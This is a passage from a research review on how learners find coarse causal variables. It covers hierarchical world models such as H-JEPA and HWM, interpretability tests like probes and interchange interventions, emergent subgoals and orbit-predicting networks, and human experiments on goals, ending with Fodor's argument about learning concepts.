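HWM lengthens the steps but uses the same description of the world at both levels. This can cause problems when the goal is less detailed than that description. For example, a four-legged robot may only need to reach a corner of a maze, but the vector describing its state may include the angle of every joint. The robot can then be in the correct corner and still seem far from the goal because its legs are in the wrong pose.

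Zhang and Terver, who were also the first two authors of the HWM paper, address this in H-JEPA. It builds on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that predicts the vector of a future observation instead of its pixels. In the simulated tasks, H-JEPA learns as follows:

1. **It encodes the observations.** Level 1 turns each image into a vector. Level 2 takes every second level-1 vector and turns it into a vector of its own with a small network. Level 3 does the same with the output of level 2, and so on.
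2. **It encodes the actions.** One step at level 1 covers five elementary actions. Each higher level compresses two steps from the level below into a macro-action of four numbers, so a single step covers 10 actions at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4.
3. **It predicts the next state.** At each level, a predictor receives recent vectors and actions, and guesses the next vector. The prediction loss is the average squared distance between the guess and the real next vector.
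4. **It penalises collapse.** The network could make the prediction loss zero by giving every image the same vector. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty called SIGReg, which looks at a batch of vectors along 1,024 random directions and measures how far their values depart from a standard bell curve. Identical vectors would produce a spike instead of a bell and incur a large penalty.

The loss at each level is therefore

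prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. All levels train at the same time, and errors at the upper levels also adjust the encoders below them.

These two terms encourage the network to leave out some details. SIGReg requires the vectors to vary, while the prediction loss penalizes variation that the predictor can't predict. The encoder can satisfy both by recording features that differ between states and are predictable one step ahead. A feature that is easy to predict over 5 actions may be nearly impossible to predict over 40, so the higher levels can lower their prediction loss by dropping it.

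Planning starts at the highest level, which searches for macro-actions whose final predicted vector is close to its vector for the goal. The first state predicted by this plan becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level tries out shorter actions in its own model, converts the predicted result into the higher level's space and measures its distance to the subgoal. It then passes down its own first predicted state as the next subgoal. Level 1 produces the actual movements, and the robot carries out ten of them before planning starts again.

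No level of a hierarchical planner has to look many steps ahead. In the maze task below, the flat planner can look up to 23 steps ahead. The top level of the three-level planner covers a similar stretch of time in five steps, and each lower level usually needs only two.

### A four-legged robot in a maze

The largest gains came in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The model takes as input a camera image and the robot's joint readings. It learned from about ten million recorded steps, half from aimless wandering and half from walks towards a goal. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks in which the robot had to reach a place three cells away, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The program that generated the example routes took 82 steps on average to cover that distance.

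The flat planner was LeWorldModel (LeWM), which is the bottom level of H-JEPA trained on its own. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four. The decline from three levels to four may be due to chance, since the results varied a good deal between seeds. The other tasks used the same procedure:

| Task | Flat | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
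| AntMaze (walk through a maze) | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom (move a dot between rooms) | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube (pick up and place a cube) | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block) | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues tested what information each level kept by training small networks to recover facts about the scene from that level's vectors. In AntMaze, the networks could recover the robot's position accurately at all four levels. The robot's body state, which includes joint angles and velocities, became harder to recover at each higher level. Images decoded from the upper levels still showed the maze and the robot's location, but the legs were blurred.

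FourRoom contains a second dot that has no effect on the agent. It moves smoothly except when it jumps to a random place, about every 35 time steps. A level-1 step covers 5 time steps and usually contains no jump, while a level-4 step covers 40 and usually contains at least one. The second dot's position faded from the higher levels, but the agent's position remained.

The upper levels thus produced something like the variable "where the robot is", without a label or reward that marked location as important. Huang and colleagues' planner dropped similar details, but it learned partly from rewards.

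Level 2 lost information about the fast parts of a scene only in tasks where they changed much faster than the slow parts. These were AntMaze, FourRoom and a task with a simulated humanoid, where Zhang and colleagues found that the fastest part varied 3 to 13 times as quickly as the slowest. In Push-T, Cube and a collection of real robot videos, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 kept nearly everything that level 1 had. When an arm moves a cube, the two change at about the same rate, so a longer step doesn't separate them.

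How fast a feature changes is also only a rough guide to whether a level will drop it. A wheel that turns quickly at a constant rate remains predictable over a long step, so an encoder can keep the wheel's angle without making prediction harder. Zhang and colleagues tested six environments, so their results can show that the pattern holds across these tasks, but not that it holds in general.

### Separating the two remedies

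H-JEPA both takes longer steps and uses coarser spaces. To measure the effect of longer steps alone, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same code and training data as H-JEPA, but with every level sharing the level-1 space. This version had a higher average success rate than the flat planner in all four tasks. Using separate spaces helped most in AntMaze, where three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as three-level HWM. It helped less in Cube and made little difference in FourRoom and Push-T.

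A second experiment tested the coarser spaces without longer steps. A flat planner predicted futures with the level-1 model but measured their distance from the goal in a higher level's space. In AntMaze, this planner reached at most 22% with the three-level model, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy. Most of the gain therefore required both coarser spaces and longer steps. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' theorem that combining skills into longer ones can allow coarser states.

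The relative benefits of longer steps and higher-level distances differed in other tasks. In FourRoom, a flat planner using the three-level model improved from 43% to 71% success when it measured distance in the level-3 space. Longer steps alone worked about as well there as the full method. In Cube, where the higher levels discarded little information, measuring distance in their spaces gave no clear benefit, but the full hierarchy still raised success from 32% to 60%. Longer steps probably account for most of that increase, but they don't explain why H-JEPA also did somewhat better than HWM.

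Distance maps of AntMaze suggest why a coarser space helps. In the level-1 space of a three-level model, nearly all places that weren't close to a chosen point were about equally far from it. At the higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors, so a planner could use it to measure progress toward the point.

Subgoals also give the planner clearer feedback. Along a successful route, the distance to the final goal sometimes stays the same or increases. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently the distance to a goal fell, on a scale where 1 means it fell at every step. Across the four tasks, the distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, while the distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.

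Zhao and colleagues provide separate evidence for giving the high level its own space. In their two-level system, Dual-WM, each high-level state summarises a short window of low-level states. Dual-WM succeeded 93% of the time in TwoRoom, a task of moving between two rooms, when the start and goal were 100 steps apart. A version with the same low-level model and planner but a space shared by both levels succeeded 47% of the time. Computing a separate space from a single low-level state gave 69%, and using a window of states without a learned encoder gave 41%. Performance was therefore best when the high level combined a window of states with a learned encoder.

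Dual-WM returns to the low-level space for the last part of each task, because two states can match at the high level and still differ in details needed to finish it. For example, a coarse level may drop details that don't affect the choice of route but are needed for parking.

An older study, *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019), instead attributes most of the benefit of hierarchy to better exploration, since an agent that pursues subgoals tries out more of its surroundings. The study tested hierarchical agents on walking, navigation and manipulation, and found that simpler agents with improved exploration did about as well.

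That finding doesn't carry over directly to HWM and H-JEPA, which learn from fixed recordings without exploring. Their hierarchies help when the planner searches for actions and judges the results. Still, both findings concern how an agent finds good behaviour. HWM's success with a single space shows that a hierarchy can make this search easier even if its upper levels contain nothing like a concept.

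### When an extra level makes things worse

H-JEPA with three levels did much worse than the flat planner on Push-T, and with four levels it almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training example must span at least 61 consecutive time steps for a three-level model and 121 for a four-level model. Push-T recordings last about 125 steps on average, so the three-level model got 58% as many examples as the flat one, and the four-level model only 14%. HWM also got worse at these depths. Each new level needs longer stretches of experience than the one below, so the number of levels a learner can form depends partly on how long its episodes last.

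Higher levels may also need a different kind of experience. In a separate AntMaze test, Zhang and colleagues trained each level of a two-level model on its own data. The model succeeded 67% of the time when level 1 learned from aimless wandering and level 2 from walks towards a goal. When they swapped the datasets, it succeeded only 2% of the time. The low level can learn what many different movements do from wandering, but wandering contains few long, coherent journeys for the high level to learn from.

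An added level can fail even when there is enough data. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, took a trained LeWM, left it unchanged and put a second level like HWM's on top. They tested the result, Hi-LeWM, on Push-T with goals at three distances from the start:

| Distance to goal | Flat LeWM | Hi-LeWM, free search | Hi-LeWM, restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94% | 89% | – |
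| 50 steps | 53% | 39% | 49% |
| 75 steps | 18% | 15% | 33% |

With free search, the second level made the planner worse at every distance, including those where hierarchy should have helped most. The problem was the subgoals that the high level chose, since the low level could follow good ones. When Caselli and colleagues gave the low level real future states from the recordings as subgoals, success at 50 steps rose to 73%.

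The planner went wrong by choosing macro-actions that made the high-level predictor predict an almost perfect ending, but through an intermediate state that was no use as a subgoal. With the macro-actions from a real recording, the predictor's error was 0.08 at the first of two waypoints and 0.22 at the second. With the planner's own macro-actions, the error was 0.35 at the first waypoint and only 0.01 at the second.

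Rubenstein and colleagues require every intervention in a coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed one for the abstraction to be faithful. Macro-actions can fail this requirement because each is a short list of numbers, and many such lists may correspond to no real sequence of movements. The high-level model will still make predictions for those lists, but nothing in the world has to match them.

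Caselli and colleagues therefore made the planner search only near macro-actions from the training recordings, which gave the results in the last column of the table. Success at 50 steps rose further, to 64%, when the planner chose its subgoals once at the start and kept to them. At 75 steps, fixing the subgoals in this way cut success from 33% to 22%, probably because errors in a longer plan went uncorrected. HWM and H-JEPA also keep their macro-actions within the range seen in training, though less strictly. Caselli and colleagues caution that LeWM is a small model, and that HWM did much better on Push-T with a larger one.

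### The background that replaced the arm

H-JEPA's method failed completely when Zhang and colleagues first applied it to DROID, a collection of real videos in which people steer robot arms by remote control. Each DROID recording has its own room, lighting and objects, whereas the background hardly changes between recordings in the simulated tasks. The encoder therefore learned to identify the scene and ignored the arm.

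This happens because the background is perfectly predictable. Suppose the encoder assigns each recording an identification number and outputs it for every frame. The predictor only has to copy the number, so the prediction loss is zero. The numbers can also follow a bell curve across thousands of recordings, so SIGReg doesn't penalize them. Zhang and colleagues prove that no penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of the vectors can rule this out. The failed models predicted accurately but had stopped representing what the actions did. When the researchers replaced a recording's actions with those from a different recording, these models' predictions changed by less than 5%.

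The fix was to train the network on a second task, inferring which action came between two successive moments from their vectors. An encoder that outputs only the identity of the scene can't do this, because the two vectors are the same whatever the arm did. To reduce the error on this task, the encoder has to record how the arm moves.

Zhang and colleagues scored plans by how closely the arm's planned path followed a recorded path chosen by a human operator. A score of 0% is no better than leaving the arm still, and 100% is a perfect match. In one set of tests with a single level, models with the extra task scored about 31%. Models without it reached about 8% at best, and further training erased that gain. With the extra task, adding a second level improved the plans further and required less computation. No robot carried out the plans.

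The extra task works only if the recordings include the actions, which most videos don't. So Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the encoder for producing vectors that change over time. This stopped the predictor from copying its input, but the resulting plans were no better than keeping the arm still.

Training a network to predict actions can also make it leave out objects that the actions don't affect, as Zhang and colleagues note in describing an earlier experiment by Sobal and others. Each video in the experiment contained three dots: one stayed still throughout the video, one responded to the agent's actions and one moved at random. A network that only predicted the next vector recorded the position of the still dot, but not of the other two. A network that also had to identify the actions recorded the dot that the agent controlled, but not the still one. If the still dot had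 marked a wall or a target, the second network would have lacked information the agent needed.

How predictable a feature is therefore does not determine whether it is causally relevant. The wallpaper behind a robot arm is easy to predict but does not affect where the arm goes. The jumping dot in FourRoom is hard to predict over long steps, so H-JEPA's upper levels drop it, which does no harm only because nothing in the task depends on it. H-JEPA receives its goal after training, so these levels would have dropped the dot even if the task had been to catch it. Causal feature learning avoids this problem by starting from a chosen effect and identifying which differences change it, whereas H-JEPA's training never specifies an effect.

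Another way to avoid losing the foreground is to choose the coarse features in advance. In *Orbis 2*, Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) built a driving model whose upper level predicts the road scene twice a second and whose lower level fills in the details ten times a second. The upper level's vectors have to match those of DINOv2, a vision network already trained on other images, and they are fixed before the predictor begins to train, so the predictor can't make its task easier by leaving out the cars. But because the coarse variables come from DINOv2, the model's success is little evidence of whether a learner could have found them by studying how driving scenes change.

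## Abstractions found in networks trained only to predict

H-JEPA's designers built several levels into it. Most networks that predict sequences, including language models, have no built-in hierarchy and learn only to predict the next item. They might form coarse variables anyway, since knowing that someone is walking to the kitchen helps to predict each of their next steps. But nobody labels these variables, so researchers have to look for them among the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Researchers can easily find variables there that the network never uses.

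### Reading a variable and changing it

The simplest method is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some fact from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

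An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the variable. Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and we hypothesize that it first computes x + y at a certain location and then adds z. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at that location. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3) and paste in the recorded activations. If the location holds x + y, it now holds 9 instead of 3, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

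One swap isn't enough, though. A network that stores x + z there would also answer 12, because 10 + 2 = 12. Pasting in activations from (9, 1, 1) separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Answer for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x + y | 13 |
| x + z | 12 |
| y + z | 3 |
| x + y + z | 11 |

Researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this measure to compare hypotheses about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers after being trained to do so.

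Networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other variables. To handle this, researchers can apply an alignment map, which describes the same activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and then translate back. Geiger and colleagues describe an example in which researchers trained a network on the task solved by the circuit with inputs A1 to A4 from the start of this report. The researchers found no sets of units that matched B1 and B2, but they found both variables after rotating the coordinates.

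Researchers can measure and set every unit of a network exactly (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2023), which gives such experiments an advantage over studies of the Pacific winds.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used both methods on networks trained to predict what goal-directed agents would do next. The agents had to visit coloured squares in a particular order while avoiding walls. Some moved one square at a time on a 7-by-7 grid, and others controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot on a 4-by-4 grid. The networks received the agents' observations and actions, but not their goals or rewards.

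The grid world had four subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours to visit. In training, agents pursued three subgoals in a row. The test task had six in a row, and none of the transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The robot trained on sequences of three colours and had to visit four in the test, also in unfamiliar combinations.

A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, could partly decode the agent's current subgoal in the grid world. Its accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probe assigned higher probability to the right subgoal as the agent's moves revealed where it was heading.

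To test whether they could control the network's subgoals, the researchers froze the network and trained a controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer to e + U·e. With the right controllers switched on in the right order, the network solved the test tasks with a high success rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could still decode the subgoal from later layers. By those layers, the network has probably computed much of the next movement, so changing the subgoal has less effect.

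Two results make it less likely that the controllers added behaviours to the network instead of triggering ones already there. The controllers worked for unfamiliar sequences, and they generally worked better when the underlying network had trained for longer, so the network contributed to the behaviour.

These controllers still depended on people to label the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a metacontroller, a second network that produces a short code z, from which it computes a controller. At each step, it proposes a new code and chooses a number β between 0 and 1:

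z now = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous z

A β of 0 keeps the old code, and a β of 1 replaces it with the new one. The metacontroller is trained on whole recordings, including later steps, to improve the frozen network's predictions. A penalty limits how much information the proposed codes can carry. The training doesn't directly reward infrequent switching, but β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the agent changed subgoals.

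This worked only with a frozen network that had already learned to predict. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour and inserted them in new situations. This raised the share of runs in which the robot reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For colour-to-colour steps that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%. The coarse rule "set the subgoal to blue and the robot goes to blue" therefore failed in most of these runs, though the codes came from noisy random samples.

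### Reinforcement learning over subgoals

A learner can use such codes to explore. The test tasks give one reward, only for completing the whole sequence. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that a trained network choosing one movement at a time would succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. By contrast, there are only 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six subgoals when each is chosen from four.

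In internal reinforcement learning, the trained network becomes part of the environment. A new policy reads the network's activations and chooses a code, which remains active until the metacontroller's switch triggers a new choice. The policy therefore makes a few long-lasting choices instead of up to 100 in the grid task or 500 in the robot task.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. For the robot, the researchers measured success relative to the expert agents, which completed about 70% of test tasks themselves. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

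- GRPO, a common method for training language models with rewards, which adjusted the network's individual movements;
- CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings;
- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step;
- a metacontroller trained together with the prediction network.

The version that chose a new code at every step often succeeded by luck early on but didn't improve. Long-lasting codes therefore seem to help with more than exploration. When a reward arrives only at the end, it is easier to work out which of six choices led to it than which of several hundred.

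The network had help finding the subgoals, however. They were already present in the behaviour of the agents that produced the data, and the researchers designed the switch to look for variables that stay constant for a while. The study is good evidence that a network can recover the coarse variables of planners by predicting their actions. Planetary orbits are a different kind of test because the data don't come from agents with plans.

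### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then asked whether the network had learned the variables of Newtonian mechanics, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

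The researchers tested whether the network represents the Newtonian variables by retraining it on 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of those variables. If the network already represents them, it should learn these functions with little further training and extrapolate in the same way for planets in similar states. Its answers were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

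They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, the network saw 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. After training on the forces in 10,000 solar systems, it made predictions for five different samples of systems. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each sample, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true variables.

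The force test is harsh in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions can learn little about that mass. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead when they trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello. About 90% of the networks' top choices were legal. When the researchers then trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike on other new tasks.

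This is a coarse variable, but it depends only on the next step. Two boards can allow the same moves now and lead to very different games, so causal states, which are defined by entire futures, would distinguish them. A network that rereads the whole game before each prediction doesn't need to store the full board between moves, which may be why a partial summary is enough.

### Ellipses and forces

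In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of Vafa and colleagues' network to learn the law of gravity to how the network was set up. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe of the symbols recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Because gravitational force depends on distance, the network needed a more accurate representation of position to calculate it reliably.

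Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. The networks then predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could see. The table shows the share of variation that linear probes recovered:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
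|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A little algebra explains the first row. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ current position + (current − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given the last two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

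The ellipse gave better long-range predictions than the force law because fitting many points averages out the noise, so a learner selecting only for accuracy would have used the ellipse. But if something such as a collision knocked a planet off course, the force law would work again as soon as the network had two positions from the new orbit, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix positions from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation.

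Their result weakens the claim that networks of this type can't learn forces, but it doesn't show that networks learn them without help. The researchers chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. All the planets also orbited the same sun, so the network didn't have to learn how mass affects the force. The evidence comes from probes, although the algebra makes it likely that the two-position network uses the force it represents.

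### When any network matches any algorithm

Interchange interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but their results depend on which functions are allowed as the alignment map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can be set to produce any possible answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

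The adding network shows roughly how this happens. Suppose it really computes y + z first, but we want to show that it computes x + y first. For the swap from (9, 1, 1) into (1, 2, 3), the output must then be 9 + 1 + 3 = 13. Since the activations still identify each input, a complicated enough map can recover the inputs, calculate 13 itself and produce the activations that the network would have for, say, (5, 5, 3). The network then outputs 13 even though the map did the addition.

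Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a language model has a variable for the order in which names appear. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a complex map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained language models with random weights.

One reply is to restrict the map, usually to rotations or other linear functions. This has some justification, since later layers can easily use information available as a weighted sum. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and evidence is growing that networks store some information nonlinearly.

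Another reply is to require the match to predict new cases. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a strange map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the map to control the network in line with the algorithm. But they deny that this control is enough to explain the network's behaviour. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the same method should also work for arrows pointing up and down. The maps for the random language models fail this kind of test. Interchange accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing.

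### Evidence from larger models

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully close the loophole. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. A linear map can then combine this unit with the activation direction that controls the verb.

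For example, suppose the idle unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (+1, −0.5). If we replace only the coordinate of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with that of "the woman", "the man" moves by (1, 1) to (0, +0.5), and the model writes "are". It looks as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although the idle unit has no effect in normal operation.

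*Parasite Features* reports that a standard search method finds false variables of this kind in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It also finds the directions these variables require in pretrained language models, where nobody has added an idle unit. High interchange accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a variable, even with a simple map. The same caution applies to Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers, which are also linear and trained to produce a particular behaviour.

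There is also some evidence of abstractions in language models. Geiger and colleagues describe work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. Kobayashi and colleagues cite evidence that a large language model plans ahead when writing rhyming poems, but they have not yet tried their metacontroller on language models.

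The small networks are especially useful for this research because researchers know the correct variables in advance. Vafa and colleagues could check for Newton's variables because those variables generated the data, and Kobayashi and colleagues knew every agent's subgoal. Nobody has a similar list of variables for ordinary text. The small studies show that training on prediction can produce usable coarse variables, and that excellent predictions don't guarantee the variables a scientist would want. They can't show how often either happens in current large models, which are trained on far more varied data.

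Large language models are also an imperfect test of whether a learner can find coarse variables without help, because their concepts may come from the people who wrote their training text, as with the predicates in *ExoPredicator*. Even if researchers proved that a language model uses a variable for temperature, the model could have learned it from written explanations instead of working it out from how hot and cold things behave.

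## Whether a coarse causal variable is a concept

Suppose a learner has worked out a variable for temperature from experience, without reading about it. Whether it also has the concept of temperature depends on what it can do with the variable. The argument's fifth premise is that the variables a learner finds by coarsening function as concepts. For that to be true, the learner must be able to sort cases with them, draw inferences from them, combine them with other concepts and use them in new tasks.

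### What a macro-variable can do

Every macro-variable sorts cases, because an abstraction map gives each detailed state exactly one coarse value. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, use this sorting to define what it means for an artificial agent to have a concept. Their simulated agent encounters 27 objects, which it sees only as the numbers 1 to 27. Each object has a hidden mass, size and electric charge, each with three possible values. The agent predicts the outcomes of six experiments, such as hanging the object from a spring or passing it near a compass. Each hidden property determines the outcomes of two of them.

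The agent uses projective simulation, in which it makes each decision by a random walk through its memory. Here the walk goes from the object to one of nine internal labels, and from the label to a prediction. The labels have no meaning at first, but each correct prediction strengthens the two links that led to it. Ried and colleagues define a set of labels as representing a variable if the agent links every object strongly to exactly one label in the set. They trained 20 agents for five million rounds each. The sets they found had 3.03 labels on average, which matches the three values of each property. One set might sort the objects into light, medium and heavy.

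Ried and colleagues add that a label counts as an abstraction only if it predicts more than one experiment. A label that predicted only how far the spring stretches would just copy the spring's reading. If it also predicts how the object moves after a collision, it represents a property that explains both results.

A macro-variable also supports some inferences by construction. If the coarse model is faithful, the learner can predict the effects the model includes under the interventions it covers. Inferences about anything else may fail. Ried and colleagues tested this by never giving the agents feedback on one pairing of an object with an experiment. Agents without labels, which memorized each pairing separately, could only guess and were right a third of the time. Agents with labels were right 69% of the time on average, though results varied widely. They could infer, for instance, that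 an object that had seemed heavy when hit would also stretch the spring.

The agents that used labels needed about 500 times as much training as the memorizing agents to learn the pairings they had practised. The researchers also gave the agents exactly the nine labels needed for three variables with three values each.

A learner can easily combine variables within a single coarse model. If it has a temperature for each of two rooms, for example, it can subtract one from the other to get the difference. The philosopher Gareth Evans set a higher standard, the generality constraint, which requires anyone who has the concepts "red", "blue", "car" and "van" to be able to think of a blue van as well as a red car. Ried and colleagues' agent meets this standard only in part. It can apply "heavy" to nine different objects, but each of its predictions uses only one label, so it never uses "heavy"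 and "positively charged" together.

A structural causal model does better because its equations can take several variables as inputs. It still can't express a thought like "no room is ever this warm", which requires logical concepts such as "no" and "ever" as well as variables.

Coarsening helps least with new tasks. A map from the molecules of a room to a temperature doesn't apply to a child with a fever. The learner needs another map for bodies, and a reason to treat the two numbers as the same quantity. It might notice that a thermometer responds to both, but it wouldn't discover this by coarsening each system separately. Many of the variables in earlier sections are also specific to one use, since the groups formed by bisimulation change with the reward and Konidaris's symbols change with the agent's skills. A macro-variable on its own is therefore closer to part of a concept than to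 a whole one.

### How goals change what people remember

If the useful variables depend on a learner's goals, there may be no single right set of concepts to find. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how goals affect the level of detail people represent. In their first experiment, 482 participants saw a black or white cube or cylinder on a machine and predicted whether the object would turn the machine on. For some participants only shape mattered, and for others only colour.

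Suppose that cubes turn the machine on, whatever their colour, and that the last object was a black cube. After 16 predictions, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants which object they had just seen. About 45% chose correctly, while 30% chose the object with the right shape but the wrong colour. Fewer made the opposite mistake. This difference was statistically significant when participants got no feedback on the last prediction (p = 0.01), but not quite when they did (p = 0.06). Participants who had made only two predictions, and so had little chance to learn the rule, remembered the object better.

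Perhaps people remembered answering "on" and then picked any object that fitted that answer. The second experiment, with 359 participants, avoided this problem. Participants watched cubes slide down ramps and predicted whether each would cross a finish line. The colours of the cube and the ramp together determined which of four positions the cube reached, but one of the two colours was enough to predict whether it crossed the line. The researchers then asked participants for the cube's exact position.

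When the line was between positions 2 and 3, participants who misplaced a cube usually kept it on the correct side. When the line was between positions 3 and 4, they were more likely to put a cube from position 2 in position 3 than in position 1, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The cubes had stopped in the same places in both cases, so the participants' goal had changed which positions they confused.

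Shin and colleagues expected no such effect after only four practice trials, but found a weaker version of it. They also expected people to confuse position 3 with position 2 more than with position 4 when the line was between positions 3 and 4, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

These two experiments show that people lose irrelevant details, but not that they represent causes. They could simply have learned which colour goes with which answer. In the third experiment, 239 participants saw only pictures taken before and after the cube moved. For half of them, the ramp sloped down towards the finish line. For the others it faced the opposite way, yet the cube still ended up on the finish-line side. The researchers then asked where cubes would go with the ramp facing each way, and sorted the participants by the explanation that fitted all their answers:

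| Explanation that fits the answers | Ramp faced the line in training | Ramp faced away in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide down ramps | 95 | 7 |
| Something pushes cubes towards the line | 6 | 27 |
| Ramps push cubes upwards | 0 | 45 |
| None of these | 19 | 40 |

The two groups had learned to predict the finish line equally well, but they generalized differently. A model that infers one of the three explanations fitted the answers slightly better than a regression on features of the pictures. Its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the regression, and it used 7 adjustable parameters instead of 16.

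The comparison favours the causal model partly because of the features the researchers chose. The regression had no feature for whether the ramp had turned round since training, so it had to predict mirror-image answers. Adding this feature and all its interactions would give the regression 32 parameters for 32 data points, so it would fit perfectly without explaining anything. The causal model predicts the asymmetry from a few assumptions, though the researchers supplied its three explanations.

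The choice of variables depends on goals, but it isn't arbitrary. Once somebody has chosen a finish line, the facts about where cubes stop determine which positions can be merged. Someone who cares about both finish lines needs three groups: positions 1 and 2 together, position 3, and position 4. Some variables are also useful for many goals, as temperature is for heating, cooking and medicine. There may be no single best set of variables, but a variable that serves many purposes is a better candidate for a concept than one that serves a single task.

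### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a new basic concept. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and confirming it.
2. Forming the hypothesis requires already having the concept.
3. Learning a concept therefore requires already having it.

To learn that cubes turn on a machine, a person has to consider the hypothesis "cubes turn it on", which uses the concept of a cube. The participants in Shin and colleagues' experiments likewise already had concepts of colour, shape and ramps. The experiments showed which of these concepts they relied on, rather than how they had acquired them.

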